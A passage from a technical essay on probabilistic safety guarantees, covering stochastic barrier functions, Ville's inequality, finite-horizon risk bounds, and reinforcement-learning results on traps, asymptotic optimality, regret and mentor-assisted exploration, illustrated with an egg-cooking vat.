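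The optimization gave each future step 0.9 times the weight of the one before it, so a step fifty steps away had about half a percent of the weight of the current one. The resulting controllers still produced long walks, which is consistent with how quickly a walker's current state stops affecting its later steps. The results come from a grid model that adds some noise of its own, and Byl and Tedrake had not yet tested the controllers on their real robot.

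### Share of time and first visits

A system's stationary distribution is informative when the system can recover from the unsafe set U. If the distribution gives U a probability of 0.1%, the system spends 0.1% of its time in U in the long run. This does not determine how soon the system first enters U.

Suppose that each visit lasts L steps on average and that, from outside U, the system enters with probability a at each step. In the long run it leaves U as often as it enters, so

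0.999 · a = 0.001 · (1/L), which gives a ≈ 0.001/L.

If the system starts outside U, the chance of at least one visit within 1,000 steps is 1 − (1 − a)^1000. This assumes that visits are well separated and that the chance of entry is the same at every step between them.

| Average length of a visit | Share of time in U | Chance of a visit within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.1% | 63% |
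| 10 steps | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 100 steps | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 steps | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Ranking controllers by the share of time they spend in U can even make the riskier one look safer. A controller that spends 0.02% of its time in U, in visits lasting one step each, has an 18% chance of a visit within 1,000 steps. One that spends five times as much time there, in visits lasting 100 steps each, has a 1% chance. If a single visit is enough to set the egg, the second controller is much better, although it would look worse in a long temperature record of a vat full of water.

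The share does give an upper bound over short periods. If the system starts in its stationary distribution, it is in U at any given step with probability 0.001, so the chance that it visits U during ten steps is at most 10 × 0.001, or 1%. Over 1,000 steps, the bound reaches 100% and is uninformative. A system that visits U at every thousandth step would attain the bound.

Kushner (1974), in *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, warned economists about this limitation. He considered a market whose prices, without random noise, might follow any of several cycles. With suitable noise, the distribution of prices converges to the same stationary distribution from every starting point. The noise has "wiped out all the detail" of the original behaviour, and the convergence result alone gives little information about the path of prices. Kushner urged analysts to keep asking about the path after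 they have settled the question of stability.

### A bound on ever entering the unsafe set

To bound the probability that a trajectory ever enters U, an engineer needs a function B of the state, a probabilistic counterpart of a barrier function, with three properties:

- B(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
- B(x) ≥ 1 in every state in U.
- From every state outside U, the expected value of B after one step is at most its present value.

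The values of B along a trajectory then form a supermartingale, a random sequence that does not rise on average. Kushner compares it to a player's fortune in an unfair game.

To derive the bound, follow the system for N steps, but freeze it if it enters U earlier. Let q be the probability that it enters U. Since B does not rise on average, its expected final value is at most B(x(0)). But the final value is at least 1 in the runs that entered U and at least 0 in the others, so its expectation is at least q. Therefore

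q ≤ B(x(0)).

The bound does not depend on N, so B(x(0)) also bounds the probability of ever entering U. This is Ville's inequality with a threshold of 1. For any threshold λ > 0, the probability that B ever reaches λ is at most B(x(0))/λ.

No smaller bound is possible without further information about the system. For example, a gambler who starts with 1 coin, bets one coin at a time in a fair game, and stops at 0 or 100 coins reaches 100 with probability exactly 1/100.

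In the 1960s, Kushner had derived the inequality for controlled systems in continuous time, with a Lyapunov function V in place of B, and used it to design controllers (*Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls*). Suppose that V starts at a tenth of its limit and the designer wants at most a 0.1% chance that it ever reaches the limit. If the controller keeps V³ from rising on average, the chance is at most (1/10)³, or 0.1%.

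A simple vat example shows why the choice of the power s in B = (deviation/10)^s matters. Each minute, the egg's deviation from 60 °C grows by a factor of 1.5 with probability 1/4 and halves with probability 3/4. The egg starts 2 degrees too warm and sets if the deviation reaches 10 degrees. The expected value of B is multiplied each minute by (1/4)·1.5^s + (3/4)·0.5^s.

| Power s | Expected change in B per minute | Bound on the chance that the egg ever sets |
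|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 0.75 | 20% |
| 2 | × 0.75 | 4% |
| 3 | × 0.94 | 0.8% |
| 4 | × 1.31 | none, since B rises on average |

The true probability is at least 0.4%, because that is the chance of four increases in a row at the start. The bound for s = 3 is therefore at most about twice the true probability.

### Bounds that grow with the horizon

In this example the disturbance is proportional to the deviation, so an egg at exactly 60 °C stays there. Kushner considered such noise uncommon. If the deviation instead halves each minute and a normally distributed disturbance with a standard deviation of 1 degree is added, the egg can go from 60 °C to above 70 °C in a single minute. The chance of this is tiny, but it never falls below some fixed positive level. The egg therefore sets eventually with probability 1, and no function B that satisfies the three conditions can start below 1.

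For constant noise, Kushner's report bounds the excursion only until the state first reaches a target region around the equilibrium. Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, bound it for a fixed number of steps instead. They observe that earlier all-time results presuppose a stable system whose noise vanishes at the equilibrium. To avoid this assumption, they let the expected value of B rise by up to a constant c at each step. Mathematicians call such a sequence a c-martingale. The expected final value of B in the derivation above is then at most B(x(0)) + cN, so

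P(the system enters U within N steps) ≤ B(x(0)) + c·N.

If B starts at 0.01 and c = 0.00001, the bound for 1,000 steps is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. It reaches 0.5 at 49,000 steps and 1 at 99,000. From there on, the bound gives no information, because every probability is at most 1.

The choice of B strongly affects how soon the bound becomes uninformative. For the vat with normally distributed noise, we can take B = (deviation/10)^s and calculate the largest expected rise c.

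| Power s | Largest expected rise c | Bound over 1,000 minutes from 60 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | empty |
| 4 | 0.00036 | 36% |
| 8 | 0.0000051 | 0.5% |

The true probability is below one in a hundred trillion. So a weak bound may result from a badly chosen function rather than a dangerous vat. Jagtap and colleagues search for the function and constants that make the bound as small as possible.

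The linear growth of the bound is partly an artefact. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) relates martingale conditions to dynamic programming, which calculates the exact probability of failure one step at a time. An induction of this kind gives a better bound if, from every state outside U, the expected next value of B is at most (1 − c)·B + c. Let qₙ(x) be the exact probability of entering U within n steps from x. The claim is that

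qₙ(x) ≤ 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ · (1 − B(x)).

For n = 0 this holds because B is non-negative, and at least 1 in U. Suppose that it holds for n − 1 steps. From a state x outside U, qₙ(x) is the expected value of qₙ₋₁ after one step, which is at most

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 − [(1 − c)·B(x) + c]) = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ · (1 − B(x)).

With B(x(0)) = 0.01 and c = 0.00001, the bound at 99,000 steps is 0.63 instead of 1, and it stays below 1 for any finite number of steps. If B is 0 while the self-destroying machine works and 1 once it is destroyed, then c equals p and the bound is exactly 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

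An all-time bound is sometimes possible even if B can rise at individual steps. Suppose B may rise by c per step but does not rise on average over any k steps. The values of B at steps 0, k, 2k and so on form a supermartingale, as do those at steps 1, k + 1, 2k + 1 and so on. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) applies Ville's inequality to each such sequence and adds the k resulting bounds, which total at most k·B(x(0)) + c·k(k − 1)/2. With k = 10 and the same numbers as before, the chance of ever entering U is at most about 10%. This is five times the bound for 1,000 steps but covers all time.

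Control barrier functions use a margin h that is positive in the safe set. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) applies Ville's inequality to a non-negative supermartingale built from M − h, where M is the largest possible margin. A large M weakens the bound. Suppose the margin starts at 1 and moves up or down by 0.01 with equal probability at each of 1,000 steps. The margin can reach 11, so B = (11 − h)/11 starts at 0.91, and the resulting 91% bound on the chance of failure is almost useless.

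*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) turns to Freedman's inequality, which also takes into account the size and variance of the steps. If no step exceeds δ and the variances of the steps add up to at most V, a margin that doesn't fall on average drops by r or more with probability at most

exp(−r² / (2·(V + r·δ/3))).

Here r = 1, δ = 0.01 and V = 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1, so the bound is 0.8%, compared with a true probability of about 0.16%.

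### Small risks renewed every second

Some controllers check only the immediate future. Suppose one ensures, at the start of every second, at least a 99.9% chance of staying safe for that second. If the risk is the full 0.1% every second, the chance of staying safe for an hour is 0.999^3600, or about 2.7%.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety*, trace the problem to controllers that constrain only the average motion or the risk over the next instant. Looking further ahead would avoid this problem, but the computation may delay the controller's response. They instead calculate in advance the probability F that the system stays safe over a long horizon from each state. The controller then checks only the next instant but picks an input that keeps F from falling below the required level on average.

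The horizon can either slide forward, so that it always covers the next hour, or shrink toward a fixed end date. A 99% chance of surviving the whole mission limits the total risk to 1%, but a 99% chance of surviving the next hour, renewed every hour for a week, could leave only a 0.99^168, or about 18%, chance of surviving the week.

### A mistaken proof of certain safety

A theorem in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) appeared to give a much stronger guarantee, safety for all time with probability 1. Its condition has the same form as the one for systems without noise. Whenever the margin h is positive, the controller must choose an input for which the expected rate of change of h is at least −h. Several later papers relied on the result.

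*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the almost-sure guarantee with a one-line counterexample. Let h follow Brownian motion, which is pure continuous noise with no tendency to rise or fall. Its expected rate of change is 0, which is at least −h whenever h is positive, so the condition holds. But Brownian motion eventually becomes negative from any starting point. Suppose the egg's temperature starts at 60 °C and follows Brownian motion, with a standard deviation of √t degrees after t minutes. It has a 32% chance of reaching 70 °C within 100 minutes and a 92% chance within 10,000 minutes.

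Without noise, the condition dh/dt ≥ −h keeps h positive, but with noise it limits only how fast h falls on average. For example, the wandering egg's mean margin stays at 10 degrees forever, even though individual eggs set.

The error is in how the proof divides up time. The proof picks a small positive level θ and splits the trajectory each time h crosses θ. It then shows by induction that h satisfies a certain lower bound on each interval in turn. For a smooth trajectory, these intervals would normally cover all time. But once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any period immediately afterwards, however short. So and colleagues show that all the crossing times therefore coincide, and the induction never gets past the first crossing time.

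They also prove a corrected theorem. Let μ be the expected rate of change of h and σ the strength of its noise. With a strictly increasing function α that is zero at zero, the new condition is

μ − σ²/h ≥ −h² · α(h).

The term σ²/h grows without limit as h approaches zero, so μ has to grow with it. If σ is 1 degree per square root of a minute, matching this term means cooling the egg by about 10 degrees a minute at 69.9 °C and about 100 degrees a minute at 69.99 °C. Half that cooling is enough to keep the egg below 70 °C, but it still requires unlimited power, which no real cooler has. Even with unlimited power, the egg has a positive probability of reaching 70 °C if the cooling grows only in proportion to 1/√h.

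Safety for all time with probability 1 is therefore not a realistic aim for a machine with limited actuators and noise that persists at the boundary of the safe set. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) gives other sufficient conditions for safety with probability 1, but also proposes a barrier function that yields a probability of staying safe.

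### Probabilities known only within limits

All these calculations need probabilities that engineers rarely know exactly. Suppose the self-destroying machine has a risk p between 0.000001 and 0.0001 per step. The probability of surviving T steps falls as p rises, so calculating it at both ends of this range gives its lower and upper bounds.

| Steps | Lowest survival (p = 0.0001) | Highest survival (p = 0.000001) |
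|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.990 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | 0.905 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.37 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 |

The same bounds hold if p changes from step to step within its range, because the survival probability is a product of factors between 0.9999 and 0.999999. At 100 steps, the engineer can guarantee a survival probability of at least 99% without knowing p more precisely. At 10,000 steps, whether the machine is reliable depends on where p lies in the range. As the number of steps goes to infinity, the value of p stops mattering, because every machine in the range eventually fails with probability 1.

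If the range for p includes zero, the limit becomes the most uncertain entry. For p between 0 and 0.0001, the probability of surviving 1,000 steps lies between 0.905 and 1, while the probability of surviving for ever is 1 if p is zero and 0 otherwise. No test can show that p is exactly zero. A machine with p = 0.0001 has a 37% chance of passing a test of 10,000 steps, and for a test of any length, a machine with a small enough positive p would pass almost every time. An engineer who assigns probabilities to the values of p can draw stronger conclusions, as Bayesian bounds on harm do.

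When the risk depends on the state, the worst case can be calculated backward. Let fₖ(s) be the probability of failure within k steps from state s. It is 1 if s is a failure state and 0 if k = 0 and s is not. Otherwise,

fₖ(s) = the sum, over all possible next states s′, of P(s, s′) · fₖ₋₁(s′).

When the probabilities are uncertain, the engineer uses the permitted values that make this sum largest at each step. If the vat drifts above 65 °C with a probability between 0.005 and 0.02 a minute, and the egg then sets with a probability between 0.0001 and 0.001 a minute, the chance of losing the batch in an eight-hour shift is between about 0.05% and 1.8%.

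Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the same recursion for controllers that are trained neural networks. Their model includes faults, such as an action that sometimes fails or happens twice. Since there are infinitely many starting states, they group the states into boxes. The controller may choose different actions for states in the same box, and the grouped model doesn't specify which one occurs. Assuming the worst one each time gives an upper bound on the probability of failure for every start in the box. The finite horizon keeps the calculation manageable because the software needs to explore only the boxes that can be reached from a start within k steps.

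Barrier functions can also allow for imprecise models. The engineer checks that the largest expected next value of B, over all the permitted probabilities, is no more than its current value. Ville's inequality then holds whichever of those probabilities are correct. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) treats systems in which the current state and the noise determine only a set of possible next states. It defines supermartingale barrier functions for these systems and uses them to bound the probability of ever reaching U by δ/Λ, where B is at most δ on the starting states and at least Λ on U.

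## Learning theorems: asymptotic optimality, regret and traps

All the calculations so far begin with a model, even if the engineer knows some of its probabilities only within limits. A reinforcement learning agent begins without one and has to learn how its environment behaves by acting in it. At each step it chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It aims to collect as much reward as possible. Suppose that such an agent controls the heating in the egg factory, that its rewards depend on the quality of the egg, and that it does not know that egg sets at 70 °C. Set egg blocks the vat permanently, so every later reward is 0. The agent could discover this by overheating the egg, but it could not then use the discovery to earn more reward.

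### Asymptotic optimality

A policy is a rule that selects the agent's actions, given everything that has happened so far. To compare policies, we give the reward r(k) at step k a weight γₖ, choose the weights so that they have a finite sum, and write Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + … for the weight that remains at step t. The value of a policy at step t is the expected weighted average of its future rewards:

V(t) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜ·r(t) + γₜ₊₁·r(t+1) + …],

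where the expectation takes the history up to step t as given. Let V\*(t) be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same history. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed two definitions. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a program can compute,

V\*(t) − V(t) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

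It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average shortfall tends to zero:

(1/t) · [the sum of V\*(k) − V(k) for k from 1 to t] → 0, with probability 1.

An example in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows the difference between weak and strong asymptotic optimality. One lever always gives reward 1 and another always gives reward 0, and an agent pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It makes only 20 mistakes in the first million steps, and its average shortfall tends to zero. But with weights γₖ = 0.99ᵏ, each mistake lowers the value at that step by at least 0.01, however late it comes. In this environment, the agent meets the weak condition but not the strong one.

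Lattimore and Hutter found that, for reasonable weights, no agent could be strongly asymptotically optimal. According to Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, this obstacle affects deterministic policies because the agent has to explore for long stretches, infinitely often. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) overcame it with Inq, an agent that explores at random moments and is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Their proof requires a bounded horizon: the number of steps carrying nearly all the remaining weight must never exceed a fixed limit. With weights of 0.99ᵏ, for instance, the next 459 steps always carry 99% of the remaining weight.

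Leike and colleagues studied an agent that uses Thompson sampling. It draws an environment at random, weighted by how probable it considers each one, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. They proved that the agent's expected shortfall tends to zero, but they did not prove a rate, and they think a rate is probably impossible for such a large class of environments. A factory owner therefore cannot use the result to predict how well the agent will do in its first year.

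### Why an agent in a trap counts as optimal

Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. Once set egg has blocked the vat, every policy earns 0, so V\*(t) and V(t) are both 0 and the shortfall is zero from then on. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) write in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that "an agent in a trap is (finally) acting optimally". An agent that blocks the vat on its first day has no shortfall on any later day, while one that has kept the vat working for ten years may still have one if it has not yet found the best temperature.

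Under these definitions, falling into a trap doesn't count as a loss, but the agent isn't required to fall into one. Cohen and colleagues went further and proved that an asymptotically optimal agent must take the risk again and again in environments with recurring dangers.

### Trying everything infinitely often

Their theorem assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that no policy's value approaches 1. The highest reward may still occur infinitely often, but it must not fill nearly all of the agent's horizon. Under this No Heaven assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event E,

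with probability 1, E happens or E becomes inaccessible.

An event E is accessible infinitely often if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which following a computable policy for k steps would bring about E with probability at least ε. Both k and ε > 0 must be the same each time. Otherwise, E becomes inaccessible.

The proof first shows that the agent never stops trying any action in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose, for example, that full vats keep recurring, but the agent runs the heating element at full power for one step with a full vat only 99 times and then never again. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent does this for the hundredth time, after which every reward is 1 for ever. Since the hundredth time never comes, the agent has the same experiences in both environments and behaves identically in both.

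In the second environment, however, one more step at full power would give the agent a value of 1 whenever the vat is full. By the No Heaven assumption, the value the agent achieves stays some distance below 1, so its shortfall does not tend to zero. Since the second environment is computable, the agent cannot be strongly asymptotically optimal. Induction extends the argument from single actions to policies that run for any number of steps.

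Therefore, if E is accessible infinitely often, the agent infinitely often follows the policy that might cause it. After N separate attempts, the probability that E has not happened is at most (1 − ε)^N, which tends to zero. Cohen and colleagues take E to be the agent's own destruction. They prove the same result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents in situations that recur with a positive long-run frequency. They also report that Inq, Thompson sampling and a third agent, BayesExp, try everything in this way even if the environment contains a heaven.

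This theorem is a limiting result and does not specify when the destruction happens. Suppose an agent takes a dangerous action at step t with probability 1/t, and each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying it. The attempts never stop, so the agent is eventually destroyed with probability 1. But it has an 87% chance of surviving its first million steps, and a 50% chance of surviving about 10³⁰ steps. To estimate the risk during a machine's working life, an engineer needs to know how often the agent explores and how dangerous each attempt is. Asymptotic optimality does not determine either quantity.

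### From "inaccessible" to "incapacitated"

Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated once its destruction becomes inaccessible. They admit that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. But they argue that a person or an autopilot that lost every means of self-destruction would also lose a great many other abilities, since even a pen can serve as a weapon.

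The argument is plausible for agents with wide powers but weak for confined ones. If an engineer fits a fuse that cuts the power early enough to keep the egg below 70 °C, the agent can no longer block the vat, because none of its actions can take the vat into U, but it can still do everything useful. The theorem does not distinguish this agent from one locked in a state where its actions have no effect.

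An event can also become inaccessible because the danger fades. Suppose only one manoeuvre can destroy the agent, and it does so with probability 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. The agent can perform it infinitely often and still survive for ever with probability 1/2, because the product (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)⋯ equals 1/2. The probability of destruction per attempt eventually falls below any fixed ε > 0, so destruction counts as inaccessible, although the agent has lost no abilities. Cohen and colleagues concede that destruction could become inaccessible for "esoteric reasons" that do not amount to true incapacitation.

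An agent can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up asymptotic optimality. A Bayesian agent, which maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs, may decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and an uncertain one that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the uncertain action always giving 0, and weights rewards by 0.9ᵏ. Trying the uncertain action at the first step has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But after a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt has a value of at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying and never discovers the reward if it becomes available at step 1,000.

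Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable in a dangerous world. But how well it works depends on the agent's initial beliefs. Leike proves that a sufficiently dogmatic prior can keep a Bayesian agent on almost any computable policy as long as the policy earns some reward, so an agent that stops exploring may have settled on a bad policy.

### Regret and recoverable mistakes

Regret compares the agent with what was possible from the start. Over the first m steps, it is

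R(m) = the highest expected total reward of any policy − the agent's expected total reward.

An agent that blocks the vat on its first day therefore has large and growing regret. Theorists consider a class of problems learnable if some algorithm has sublinear regret on every problem in the class, meaning that the average regret R(m)/m tends to zero.

Leike shows with a two-action example that problems with traps are not learnable in this sense. In one environment, action α leads to a reward of 0 forever and β to a reward of 1 forever. In another, the two actions are swapped. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in before it acts, so choosing either action with certainty gives a regret of m in one of them. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of m/2 in both, which still grows in proportion to m.

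Most regret theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, so that the agent can get from any state to any other. One bound that Leike cites is of order d·S·√(A·m), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The diameter d is the average number of steps needed to get between the two states farthest apart. If workers need a million steps to unblock the vat, d is at least a million, but R(m)/m still tends to zero. If nobody can unblock it, d is infinite and the bound places no limit on regret.

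Leike's own condition, recoverability, is more precise. Suppose the agent follows some policy π until step t and then switches to the optimal one. The environment is recoverable if, even for the worst π,

| E\*[V\*(t)] − E^π[V\*(t)] | → 0 as t → ∞,

where E\* is the expectation if the agent has followed the optimal policy from the start and E^π if it has followed π. Under this condition and some mild conditions on the weights, Leike proves that an agent whose expected shortfall tends to zero also has sublinear regret. This theorem turns a claim about the agent's present position into a claim about its whole history, and it needs recoverability because a trap would separate the two.

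Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the weights as well as on the environment's dynamics. Suppose any mistake leads to ten steps without reward, and the best policy otherwise earns 1 at every step. With weights of 0.99ᵏ, those ten steps always account for 9.6% of the remaining value, so the difference in value does not vanish. With Leike's slower weights, exp(−√k)/√k, they account for about 39% at step 100, 4.9% at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000.

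Cohen and colleagues object that theorists have assumed ergodicity when preparing agents for dangerous environments. They argue that an algorithm designed for normally distributed noise often does only slightly worse under real noise, whereas one designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world with them. The assumption can still hold in a simulator or a laboratory where someone resets the agent. Cohen and colleagues compare this with childhood, when parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck.

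### Small average regret with near-certain disaster

A learner's average regret can tend to zero even if the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. A perfect policy gets 1 per round, and the learner gets 1 − 1/√T in each of T rounds. The learner's average regret is then 1/√T, which tends to zero as T grows. For T = 10,000, the learner has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, so its total regret is 100 and its average regret is 0.01. But its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all 10,000 rounds is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

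The total regret has to vanish, and not just the average. For T = 10,000:

| Risk per round | Average regret | Total regret | Chance of surviving every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T = 1% | 0.01 | 100 | 2 in 10⁴⁴ |
| 1/T = 0.01% | 0.0001 | 1 | 37% |
| 1/(T·√T) = 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 99% |

The average regret tends to zero in every row as T grows, but the chance of survival tends to 1 only in the last row. The chance of catastrophe is at most the total regret, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

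### Exploring through a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either takes the action that seems best under its current beliefs or lets the mentor choose. The mentor doesn't have to be nearly optimal, but the people who appoint it must trust it not to cause the disaster they fear.

The hard part is deciding when to defer. Mentee begins with a probability distribution over possible environments and possible mentor policies. It calculates how much it would expect to learn, measured as the change in these probabilities, from letting the mentor act for m steps. Write G(m, k) for this quantity as Mentee calculated it k steps ago. The probability of deferring is then

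β = the sum, over every m ≥ 1 and every k from 0 to m − 1, of min(1, η·G(m, k)/m) / (m²(m + 1)),

where η sets how readily Mentee explores. The terms with k > 0 give Mentee some chance of continuing to defer for all m steps of a promising stretch.

Two theorems hold if the horizon is bounded and the initial distributions include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. With probability 1,

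β → 0, and
the lower limit of V(t) − V_mentor(t) is at least 0.

Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's policy, and its need for help fades because there is only a finite amount to learn. For example, if 1,024 possibilities are equally likely at the start, identifying the true one takes 10 bits of information, so stretches of mentoring that each yield 0.1 bits on average can occur only about 100 times on average.

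The second theorem is also a limiting guarantee. V_mentor(t) is the mentor's value from the position Mentee has reached, so if Mentee blocks the vat, neither Mentee nor the mentor could earn anything from there, and the inequality still holds. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not guarantee Mentee's overall safety. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but when it acts on its own beliefs, poor generalization could still lead to its destruction.

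Their experiment provides some evidence about a finite period. Agents moved on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each square held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were, avoided them and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than its mentor, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. The last three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. Twenty runs are too few to detect a small risk of entering a trap, and a mentor that already knows every trap is the most favourable case.

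### Maximizing the chance of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, bound the chance of catastrophe itself. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it the right action according to the mentor's own policy. The payoff μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened so far. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore the product of the payoffs, and its regret is

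R_T = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs).

The agent never sees the payoffs, since in practice one observes only whether a catastrophe occurred. To learn about inputs it has not asked the mentor about, it relies on an assumption called local generalization. If the agent meets input x and copies what the mentor would do for another input x′, its payoff differs from the mentor's payoff at x by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L.

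This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm whose number of questions is sublinear in T, the worst-case expected regret tends to 1. In the worst case, the agent is therefore almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The construction uses random numbers between 0 and 1 as inputs and divides the interval into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges to L/(2f) in the middle. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in the next. Suppose T is a million, L = 1, the agent asks 1,000 questions, and there are about 31,600 sections. The agent has to guess in at least 97% of sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time. A wrong guess carries an average risk of only about 0.000008, but over a million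 rounds the chance of survival is about 2%. With 100 million rounds, 10,000 questions and a million sections, the chance of survival is about 4 in a million.

The number of sections must be between the number of questions and T. With more than T sections, the wrong actions would be too mild to matter, and with fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask about every section.

The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too rich. One measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. If every policy in the class has the form "heat below some temperature, and not above it", the dimension is 1, because no such policy heats only the warmer of two eggs at different temperatures. A finite VC dimension suffices if the inputs are random and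 not too concentrated. If an adversary may choose the inputs freely, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. Even these temperature rules have infinite Littlestone dimension when the temperature can take any value in a range.

The algorithm combines two methods:

- It gives weights to the policies in the class, lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and draws a policy according to the weights. This limits the number of mistakes.
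- It asks for help if the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the proposed action. By local generalization, this limits the risk from each mistake.

For inputs with n dimensions, the expected regret is then of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help is of order T^(−1/(4n+2)), apart from logarithms and constants. For T = 1,000,000, these factors are:

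| Dimensions of the input | Factor for total regret | Factor for share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

With ten dimensions, T would have to reach 10⁴² to bring the regret factor down to 0.01. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but its bound is weak at any practical horizon when the description of the world has many dimensions.

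The bound also measures safety only relative to the mentor. If the mentor avoids catastrophe with probability 99.9% per round, the mentor's chance of avoiding it for 10,000 rounds is about 0.005%, so an agent that is certain to cause catastrophe has almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues respond that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application without one.

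### Regret that vanishes with the horizon

The total regret in this theorem tends to zero as the planned number of rounds T grows, not as time passes within a run. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, note that this may seem counterintuitive, because if the mentor is optimal, the sum of the agent's shortfalls can only grow from one round to the next. Total regret is lower for larger T because the algorithm receives T in advance and is more cautious when T is larger. With one-dimensional inputs, the 2024 algorithm asks for help if the nearest relevant input is more than T^(−2/3) away, a threshold of about 0.002 for 10,000 rounds and 0.0001 for a million.

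Suppose, for simplicity, that the total risk is 1/√T, spread evenly over the T rounds. An agent set up for 10,000 rounds then has a total risk of 1%, or one in a million per round. An agent set up for a million rounds has a total risk of 0.1%, or one in a billion per round. If the factory keeps the first agent running for a million rounds at its original risk per round, the total risk rises to 63%.

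The result therefore gives a separate finite-horizon guarantee for each T, not an all-time guarantee. An agent that does not know T behaves the same way in its first hundred rounds whatever T is, so any risk it takes in those rounds remains part of the total risk. The 2025 paper mentions that a standard way to do without T is to restart the algorithm with a longer horizon whenever the old one runs out. Restarting can keep the average regret small, but it cannot remove a risk the agent has already taken.

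### When actions change the later states

In the 2024 model, the mentor and the agent are judged on the same sequence of inputs. In a factory, though, today's heating affects the state of the vat tomorrow. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues covers such systems without resets, including those with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. The mentor and the agent start from the same state, and regret is the difference between the total rewards they earn on their own paths. This definition correctly gives the agent a regret close to T if the mentor keeps the vat working and earns 1 at every step while the agent blocks it at the first step.

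The paper proves that both the regret and the number of questions can be of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring logarithms and constants, so the average of each per time step tends to zero. This follows from a bound on catastrophe. Suppose the agent's mistakes over the whole run add at most δ to the probability of leaving the paths the mentor would take. No run can lose more than T in reward, so the expected loss is at most about T·δ. If δ tends to zero as T grows, the regret is sublinear.

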